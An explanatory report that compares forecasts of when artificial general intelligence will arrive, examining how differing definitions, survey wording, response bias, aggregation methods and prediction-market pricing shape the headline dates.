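# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and how far analysts and futurists can be trusted

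## What is being forecast, and who does the forecasting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, unlike earlier AI programs that did one thing, such as playing chess. Researchers, professional forecasters, market analysts, futurists and heads of AI companies publish dates for its arrival. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. A month later Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, predicted it would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The median expert on one large panel says 2050, and AI researchers' answers to one survey question gave a date of 2116.

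Comparing these dates directly is of little use because they mostly refer to different events. Musser (2026) notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI began in technical papers and that its meaning has slipped since. Huang gave no definition or test for what he said had arrived, and neither did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who made a similar claim about his company's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out both omissions in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Two months later the writer Ethan Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" there. The same month Elon Musk announced that superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, was already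 here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that nobody yet has a car that can drive itself in all conditions, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

LeCun's reply is a good one only if driving counts. Even the modest phrase "matches humans at most tasks" doesn't specify which tasks count or which humans set the standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* raises this difficulty.

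### The tests

Six milestones recur in the serious forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast for points, has one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the "first general" one. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, the public and forecasters with top accuracy records, has its own definition of AGI, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when the "automated coder", a step on the way to AGI, will arrive.

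| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Counts, on the wording | Cheaper than the workers |
| FAOL | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better than human workers | Counts | Cheaper than the workers |
| "Weakly general" AI | One unified system passes four tests that a typical college-educated person finds easy | Does not count | None |
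| "First general" AI | One unified system passes four tests that at least some humans can complete | Counts | None |
| LEAP's AGI | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Does not count | At most five times the cost of the human labour |
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Does not count | None stated |

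The weakly general test is the easiest by a long way. It began life under a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its original wording has these four parts:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense tells the reader what a pronoun refers to;
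- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single, unified system has to pass all four parts, so it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example. But a system could pass all four and still be unable to do any job.

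The test for the first general system is much harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question from another forecasting site, describes the first part as a two-hour Turing test in which participants can also send images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine. The other three parts are a broad academic exam, a set of programming problems at job-interview level, and the assembly of a model car from written instructions. Because the last part requires robotics, a system could do all desk work and still fail.

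The researchers' combined forecast reached even odds in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents had also considered particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant, AI researcher) just before the FAOL question but not before the HLMI one, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Some may also have pictured firms replacing their staff, although both questions specified feasibility, not adoption. The change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, which is more than most disagreements between named forecasters.

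The gap between what is possible and what is in use complicates forecasts well beyond this survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by humans, separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, companies build it into products and workflows, and society measurably changes. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be far shorter this time. But a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

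The six milestones fall at different points along this line. An automated coder could exist inside one company for months before outsiders knew of it, but LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a price some employers would pay. LEAP's definition is probably the closest of the six to what people ordinarily mean by AGI, at least for office work. However, in a footnote to the same post, the Forecasting Research Institute uses a different threshold, beating top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

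### Medians, quartiles and the shape of a forecast

A forecast date such as "2035" normally comes from a probability distribution, which gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. The median is the year when this probability reaches 50%. The lower and upper quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%, so the forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive between them.

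A median date alone is a poor basis for planning because it doesn't show how widely a forecaster's probabilities are spread. In January 2023 eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) each estimated when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test against a very knowledgeable human. One of them gave a 10% chance by 2025, 40% by 2030, 50% by 2035, 65% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The median is 2035, but interpolating between these points gives about a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2029 and about the same chance that it still won't have arrived by 2060. The forecaster named no year for 90% because they thought some unrelated catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving.

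These distributions nearly always have a long late tail, because there is a limit to how early AGI can arrive but not to how late. In October 2025 a Metaculus page, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), also listed the site's forecast for the first general system, with a median of June 2033 and quartiles at October 2028 and June 2045. The early quartile is less than five years before the median, and the late one is twelve years after it.

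The skew also separates the median from the mode, the single most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his median for an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) to 2028 by the time it came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his team kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year.

LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for AGI is conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). Since the conditional forecast has an upper quartile of 2065, that happens somewhere in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians taken over different people's answers, but it is several years later than 2050.

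Surveys rarely collect a full probability distribution from each respondent. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three points, either the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% or the probabilities for three set years. They then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgement. The "median" of such a survey is therefore the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

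### Keeping score

The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. The score for one question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for many questions is the average. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Suppose there are ten questions and seven of the events happen. Forecaster A said 70% each time. A's Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the three, for an average of 0.21. Lower is better. Forecaster B said 95% each time and averages about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A is well calibrated, because events A calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, while B is overconfident. A good score also depends on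 telling which events are more likely, which A did not do. Forecaster C said 90% for the seven that happened and 10% for the three that didn't, and scores 0.01.

On average, the Samotsvety forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030. If it doesn't, that forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.10, where lower is better, and a sceptic who said 5% will get 0.0025. If it does, the scores will be about 0.48 and 0.90. Either way, one result is about as much evidence of a forecaster's skill as one rainy day is of a meteorologist's. AGI will arrive at most once, so there will never be the many similar questions needed to measure calibration. Forecasts of later dates may not be resolved within a forecaster's career. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI closes on 1 January 2200.

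Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. Under the original Metaculus wording, the person who wrote the question and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by majority vote. LEAP relies on the opinion of its own panel. Both arrangements are reasonable, but people could still disagree about whether the event has happened.

Forecasters also turn to questions that resolve sooner than those about AGI. LEAP's panellists, for example, also predicted how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete by the end of 2026, as measured by the testing organisation METR. Good scores on such questions are some evidence of skill, but Sarma and colleagues argue that no one knows how far that skill carries over to AGI, because no AGI forecast has yet resolved. Samotsvety acknowledges that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved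 within twelve months.

### The people who give the dates

Superforecasters are the only group of AGI forecasters whose standing depends on accuracy. They earn the title through top records in scored tournaments, and would lose it after a run of bad forecasts. Their weaknesses are the one just described and a limited knowledge of AI. AI researchers know the field, but universities and laboratories reward them for papers and working systems, and nobody loses a job over a bad date given to a survey. Grace and colleagues describe their own survey respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise deserves more weight.

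This report uses "analyst" broadly, to mean anyone who forecasts from data or models for clients, an institution or a forecasting platform. The group includes the AI Futures Project, which publishes a model and regular updates, so outsiders can see when its forecasts change. It also includes Gartner, a market-research firm that earns its money by advising companies. Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* offers clients five attitudes to AGI, from "coming" to "impossible". It repeats arrival dates of 2025 from Sam Altman of OpenAI and 2029 from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, along with "unlikely before 2050" from unnamed others. It gives no date of its own, which is prudent but leaves no forecast to score. When a news story credits a year to "analysts", the year may have come from a chief executive or a futurist.

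Futurists publish long-range predictions under their own names and depend on books, talks and an audience for their living. A vivid prediction with a definite year serves them better than a probability distribution with a tail running past 2100. That doesn't prove the year is wrong, and critics can at least check a definite date such as Kurzweil's 2029.

Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, so their dates carry some information, but these leaders also need investors, recruits and the attention of governments. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing the most are often the ones that predict the earliest dates, and that the spending and the forecasts can reinforce each other. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may well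 believe what he said, but a forecast also meant as a warning is hard to read as a plain estimate.

Several of the best-known forecasters belong to two groups. Hassabis is a Nobel Prize-winning researcher and runs a company. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, co-wrote one of the main papers on how AI performance improves with computing power. Kokotajlo is an analyst when he updates a model and something close to a futurist when he writes a scenario. Eli Lifland took part in the Samotsvety exercise and also co-writes the AI Futures Project's updates, so agreement between those two sources would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

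## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports one of the early surveys of expert opinion, conducted in 2012 and 2013. It asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. About 550 people received the questions and 170 answered. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. "Most professions" is a much lower bar than "every task", so the 2040 date isn't comparable with later ones. The sample is a bigger problem, because about two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI itself, and people who attend AGI conferences probably take the idea more seriously than the average computer scientist does. The 29 who answered from a list of the hundred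 most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050 for the 50% chance.

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project on the future of AI, has tried to avoid this problem by inviting people based on their publications, regardless of their interest in AGI. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the next two rounds it added three more conferences and a journal. The questions have stayed nearly the same, so the surveys show how opinion has changed.

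| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round, the figure AI Impacts first published. Grace and colleagues got 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

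AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, Grace's team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake. The 2042 date reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, and nobody has yet published a comparable figure for their current views.

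Most of the change in the HLMI date came between 2022 and 2023, when it moved by 13 years. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and it moved by another five in the last round. The 13-year shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities and found *p* = 0.0001, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about once in ten thousand tries if the two groups held the same views. The longer invitation list doesn't explain the shift either, because researchers who had published at the two original conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023. These results don't show whether the year's events justified such a large change.

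The dates for the other questions have not moved earlier as steadily. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date did not change, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. News stories about researchers bringing their forecasts forward usually rely on the HLMI question alone.

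### From three answers to one curve

Respondents each give three probabilities for different time spans, rather than a single year such as 2047. A researcher might give a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60.

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the answers. When someone entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, they converted it, so "2033" became 10. They replaced "never" with 100 million years, and report that the exact size of this number made no difference. They discarded answers in which the probability fell over time, since an event can't become less likely to have happened by a later date.

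They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. In this family of smooth curves, the probability of arrival at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Because the curve has two adjustable numbers and three points to match, it usually passes near the points but not exactly through them. The result for person *i* is *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years.

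The last step is to average these functions at every date:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The published date is the year when *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5.

An invented example shows the effect of averaging forecasts. Three researchers have medians of 10, 20 and 100 years, and each has the simplest gamma curve (*k* = 1). After 23 years they put the probability of arrival at about 80%, 55% and 15%, which averages 50%, so the group's median is 23 years. The average of their three medians is 43 years. The third researcher has little influence on the group's median, because the lowest probability anyone can contribute at any date is zero, but has more influence on the late end of the curve. The group takes 175 years to reach 90%, while the middle researcher takes 66.

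The same thing happens at the early end, where the optimists supply most of the probability. In the 2023 round the averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. That average could come from most researchers answering about 10%, or from a tenth of them being certain and the rest giving no chance at all. The real answers lie between those extremes, with individual curves scattered across most of the graph. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around the average shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. It got narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, though the researchers were no closer to agreeing. They may not have known how far apart they were. Asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

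Adamczewski reworked the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's points, and the combined result hardly changed. He preferred to combine the curves by taking the median across respondents at each date, though he considered the average reasonable too. His larger change was to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single estimate, partly because other people had reported the HLMI date far more often. The headline forecast therefore depends less on the statistics than on which question is reported.

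### How the wording moves the date

Half of the respondents in the 2023 round estimated years for three set probabilities. The other half estimated probabilities for three set periods, which for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

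Respondents received one of the two versions at random, so the wording must have caused the difference. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. One possible cause is that respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years listed take 40 years to be a reasonable length of time to wait, but nobody has shown this. The 2047 date combines two quite different answers, and using only one version would have given a date seven years earlier or ten years later, depending on the version.

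This 17-year effect is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But it can't explain the shift, because both rounds used both versions, and even the longer of the two groups' forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL, still 56 years in the latest round, is harder to explain. Random assignment again rules out differences between the respondents as the cause. Other answers in the 2023 survey allow a rough test of some of the several possible explanations.

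Only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisrupted. This difference could explain a few years of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but not most of it. The HLMI curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it must have been around 30% in 2037, when the FAOL curve was at only 10%. For fear of disruption, such as a war or a ban, to turn 30% into 10% on its own, respondents would have had to believe there was a two-in-three chance of science breaking down within fourteen years.

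Another suggestion is that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, they should have expected plumbers and electricians to be automated last. Just before the FAOL question, the surveyors asked each person to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computer and mathematical work (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39). Of these, only healthcare involves a lot of skilled manual work. Many researchers apparently think their own kind of job will be among the last to be automated.

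If some respondents estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, this would push the date back by decades, but the survey doesn't show how many did. The most plausible explanation is that the list of jobs before the FAOL question brought the obstacles to mind. The data can't confirm this, because everyone who answered the question had gone through the list first. The surveyors could test it by giving half of the respondents the FAOL question without the list.

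Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate, which uses neither the HLMI nor the FAOL wording. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they began working in it, then extended that rate forward. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen. The median was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date, but less strongly than it seems to. The method ignores any acceleration, which makes its estimate too late, but it also describes the typical area of AI, while HLMI and FAOL both require even the slowest area to reach human level.

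Both milestones are harder than AGI as people usually define it, because they allow no exceptions and include physical work. Researchers asked when a machine will be able to do nearly all cognitive work should therefore give an earlier year than they give for HLMI. AI Impacts has not published that estimate.

### Who answers, and how carefully

In every round, most of the invited researchers didn't take part. In the comments under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the third round, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have given different answers if they had. In an earlier discussion, under *2022 ai expert survey results*, someone asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, had attracted people who shared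 its worries. Someone admitted in reply that there were no data on selection and no obvious way to get any.

Grace has since answered the critics at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that a response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered each person $50 after a pilot showed that payment brought in many more replies. In 2022 she tested different logos and affiliations, and the response rate before reminders was 8–9% with each combination of logos. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

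These checks are better than those in most surveys, but not all of them answer lilly's objection. The completion figures show that people didn't quit when they reached the questions about extinction, but they can't show what the people who never started were thinking. Grace says the comparison of logos wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

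Her most convincing check was of respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI risk, yet their median estimate for the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is fairly good evidence against the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures. It is much weaker evidence about the AGI dates, because a sample that is representative on one question can be skewed on another.

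Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, but AI Impacts found that they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Full participation by this group would have made the survey's forecast date slightly earlier. Portfolio reports another probable bias in the same direction. The leading AI companies have been publishing less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names, so the 2024 sample probably has too few of their researchers. If those researchers share their employers' expectations, a fuller sample would have given an earlier date.

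None of this rules out a large bias in the other direction. Suppose that the 85% who didn't answer in 2023 would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 on average, not 50%. The average for everybody would then be 41.5%, and it would not reach 50% until some years after 2047. In the latest round, 90% didn't answer. The trend is more reliable than any single date, because a constant bias can't produce a change between rounds. But the response rate has halved since 2016, so the bias may have changed too.

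The criticism that respondents gave the question little thought seems to me more serious than the criticism about selection. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many other subjects. Only about a tenth of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. If people had already worked out when they expected HLMI to arrive, their estimates shouldn't double because a form asks for a probability instead of a year.

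Grace accepts much of this. In the FAQ she calls the experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. But she argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than one unstated guess by whoever is in charge. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate. That works when the errors are independent and cancel out. An error caused by a question's wording doesn't cancel, because the wording pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction.

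### The LEAP panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks new questions of its LEAP panel, which is made up of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Because the same people return, their views can be compared over time. The institute asked its conditional question about AGI in the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave about an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

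The definition of AGI requires a system to beat professionals as they performed in 2025, so the bar won't rise if lawyers and accountants get better at their jobs with the help of AI. However, panellists have to predict when people will agree that AGI has arrived. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2045. A delay is likely because it will be hard to show that one system beats the top tenth of workers in *every* office occupation. An impressive product could also convince a majority before it meets the definition. By 2050 the panel will consist largely of different people, whose standards today's members can only guess.

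Two conditions therefore apply to the 2050 date, and both are easy to overlook. The Institute itself headlines the result as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Readers who stop there will think experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050, but without the condition, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. The early dates need the same correction, so a 25% chance by 2039 falls to about 20% when multiplied by 80%.

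It's odd that LEAP's date for AGI, 2050, is eight years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, 2042. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and may cost five times as much as a human, while HLMI allows none of this. The AI Impacts researchers answered in December 2024, some sixteen months before LEAP's experts. If both groups had been estimating the same thing carefully, LEAP's date would have been the earlier one. The delay before the panel agrees may explain part of the difference, and so may the mix of people, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers who don't build AI systems. I wouldn't read the difference as information about the technology.

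Another question in the same wave suggests that LEAP's experts expect AI to have very large effects without AGI, or at least before everyone agrees to call it that. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. On average, they put a 24% chance on level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% on level 10, which includes the rise of humans. The total of 35% is higher than the roughly 20% chance that the panel will have agreed on AGI by 2039, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is an average, which a few extreme views can raise, and the second comes from medians.

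The panel's forecasts have moved slowly towards larger effects. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the impact question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. By contrast, the forecast in the AI Impacts survey shifted by 13 years between two rounds, although the two questions use different scales.

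### Scaling and the Cybernews poll

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches, mainly with larger models and more computing power, would lead to AGI. Sceptics can fairly cite this against the claim that researchers expect bigger models to be enough. But it isn't a forecast that AGI will arrive late, since a researcher can believe both that AGI needs another idea and that someone will have it next year. The finding may also soon be out of date, because "current approaches" meant the methods in use around the beginning of 2025.

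In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports the results. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. In total, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive by about 2031.

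These dates are much earlier than any in the AI Impacts series, but the poll doesn't establish that opinion has swung since 2024. The 22.3% is 23 people, and even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The sample was open to people who had contributed to preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed, whereas AI Impacts invites conference authors. The definition is also easier to meet, requiring "a wide range" of tasks rather than "every task". Opinion may well have shifted after two years of rapid progress, but the different question and sample could produce earlier dates on their own.

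The respondents' answers about method are hard to reconcile with their dates. When Cybernews asked what AGI would require, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said existing methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they were enough. But 66% had said that AGI was already here or would arrive within about five years, so at least 18% of the sample must believe both this and that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Some of them may have a particular breakthrough in mind, but others probably answered each question without considering the other.

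## Where the mid-2030s date comes from

The claim that analysts expect AGI in the mid-2030s comes from several forecasts, not a single study. These forecasts circulated in the winter of 2025–26: a crowd forecast of 2033, one analyst's median of January 2035, a play-money market's estimate of 2035, a well-known engineer's estimate of a "decade", and Gartner's estimate that AGI was more than ten years from widespread use. News stories and round-up articles often treated these as one opinion, although they refer to different events. Many of the forecasters have since moved to earlier dates.

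### The Metaculus forecast

The crowd forecast comes from Metaculus's question on the "first general" AI system, whose tests include assembling a model car from written instructions. Saved copies of the page, including one kept by Longterm Wiki, show how the median forecast has moved.

| Date of copy | Median forecast | Years away (about) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
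| August 2025 | July 2032 | 7 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7½ |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4 |

None of these medians is as late as 2035. The closest is from late 2025, and ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes a slightly later median of about November 2033. Rounding that to "the mid-2030s" was fair at the time, but it no longer describes the forecast accurately.

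The gap between the quartiles on Metaculus has narrowed as well, from almost sixteen years in December 2024 (July 2027 to April 2043) to about eight and a half years in the latest forecast (March 2028 to October 2036). The forecasters still give a one-in-four chance that the system will arrive after the mid-2030s. In February 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 10 October 2026, and that day passed with the question still open.

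The year 2035 comes from an older Metaculus question. *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani's round-up of forecasts on the technology-research site AIMultiple, reports that 81 people had answered it in 2022. The question was when *top forecasters* would expect the first AGI, so the 81 were predicting other people's opinions, not the event itself. They were also far fewer than the roughly 1,900 people who answered the main question.

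### How many forecasts become one date

Metaculus forecasters enter a probability curve over dates, not a single year. The site combines each person's latest curve, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the result. The 1,900 forecasters include everyone who has answered since the question opened in August 2020, and some have presumably not looked at it for years. A fairly small group of active users can therefore move the median, so the drop of almost two years between July and October 2026 doesn't mean most of the 1,900 changed their minds.

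The effect of combining forecasts is easier to see with Samotsvety, because the group published all eight members' answers from January 2023. Their median years were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. The team's headline date, 2041, is the average, and the two latest forecasts make it later than the other six. The median of the eight years is 2038, so the same answers could be cited for "the late 2030s" or "the 2040s".

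Pooled probabilities are less sensitive to such outliers than pooled years. Samotsvety pooled its probabilities in three ways and recommends the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). This method multiplies the odds from *n* forecasts, takes the *n*th root to get the pooled odds *o*, and converts them back to a probability with *o*/(1 + *o*). For example, forecasts of 20% and 40% have odds of 0.25 and 0.67, which pool to 0.41, or a probability of 29%. Their ordinary average is 30%. Samotsvety's three methods gave a 31%, 30% and 30% chance of AGI by 2030.

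The choice of forecasters affects the forecast far more than the formula does. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares Metaculus with 33 superforecasters who in 2022 answered a question with the same definition of AGI. The superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, while Metaculus forecasters in January 2025 gave the same chance by 2027. Some of that twenty-year gap comes from timing, since ChatGPT was released in between. But 80,000 Hours also thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, while the superforecasters knew less about the field and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power used in training.

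80,000 Hours also argues that the definition is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. It includes a robotics test, although robotics lags behind the rest of AI, but it doesn't require long independent projects or original scientific ideas. A system that passed might therefore still be unable to do most remote jobs. Even if the forecast is right about when AI will pass the four tests, it could be years too early or too late for AGI as most people mean it.

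### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts instead of entering probabilities. A contract might pay $1 if a named company achieves AGI by 2030 and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents implies a chance of roughly 40%, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. No one has to decide how to average the forecasts, and people who are more confident can bet more.

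Contract prices are a better guide to the probability traders assign to an event when the contracts pay out soon. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere could turn 34 cents into 50 cents in ten years, so a contract with an even chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth at most about 34 cents today. Unless the platform pays interest on the money it holds, reading the price as a probability would give 34% when traders believe the chance is 50%.

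Manifold, which supplies two of the dates near 2035, runs on play money. This removes the interest problem but also most of the incentive. Dilmegani reports that, as of January 2026, more than 1,100 people on one Manifold market predicted that an AI would first pass a "high-quality, adversarial Turing test" in 2035. That is a single test of conversation, not of general ability. A few weeks later, 178 Metaculus forecasters predicted that an AI would pass a similar-sounding test in April 2029.

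The other market copies Metaculus's question on the first general system. In April 2026 Manifold gave an expected year of 2036, while the Metaculus median a month earlier was September 2032. The market had 23 traders, so its estimate may not mean much. Its expected year is also an average, and the long late tail of an AGI forecast pulls the average well past the median. Someone who gives 60% to 2030, 20% to 2040 and 20% to 2060 has a median of 2030 and an expected year of 2038. This may explain part of the difference between "early 2030s" and "mid-2030s".

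Traders on the real-money markets were betting on OpenAI, not on AGI in general. In January 2026, according to Dilmegani, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and traders on Polymarket gave it 9% by 2027. Metaculus forecasters then gave about a 25% chance that some developer would achieve AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which works out at around 31% by 2030. One company can't be more likely to achieve AGI than all companies together, so the Kalshi traders were either much more optimistic than the Metaculus forecasters or, more probably, betting on an easier test.

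### Old forecasts with new dates

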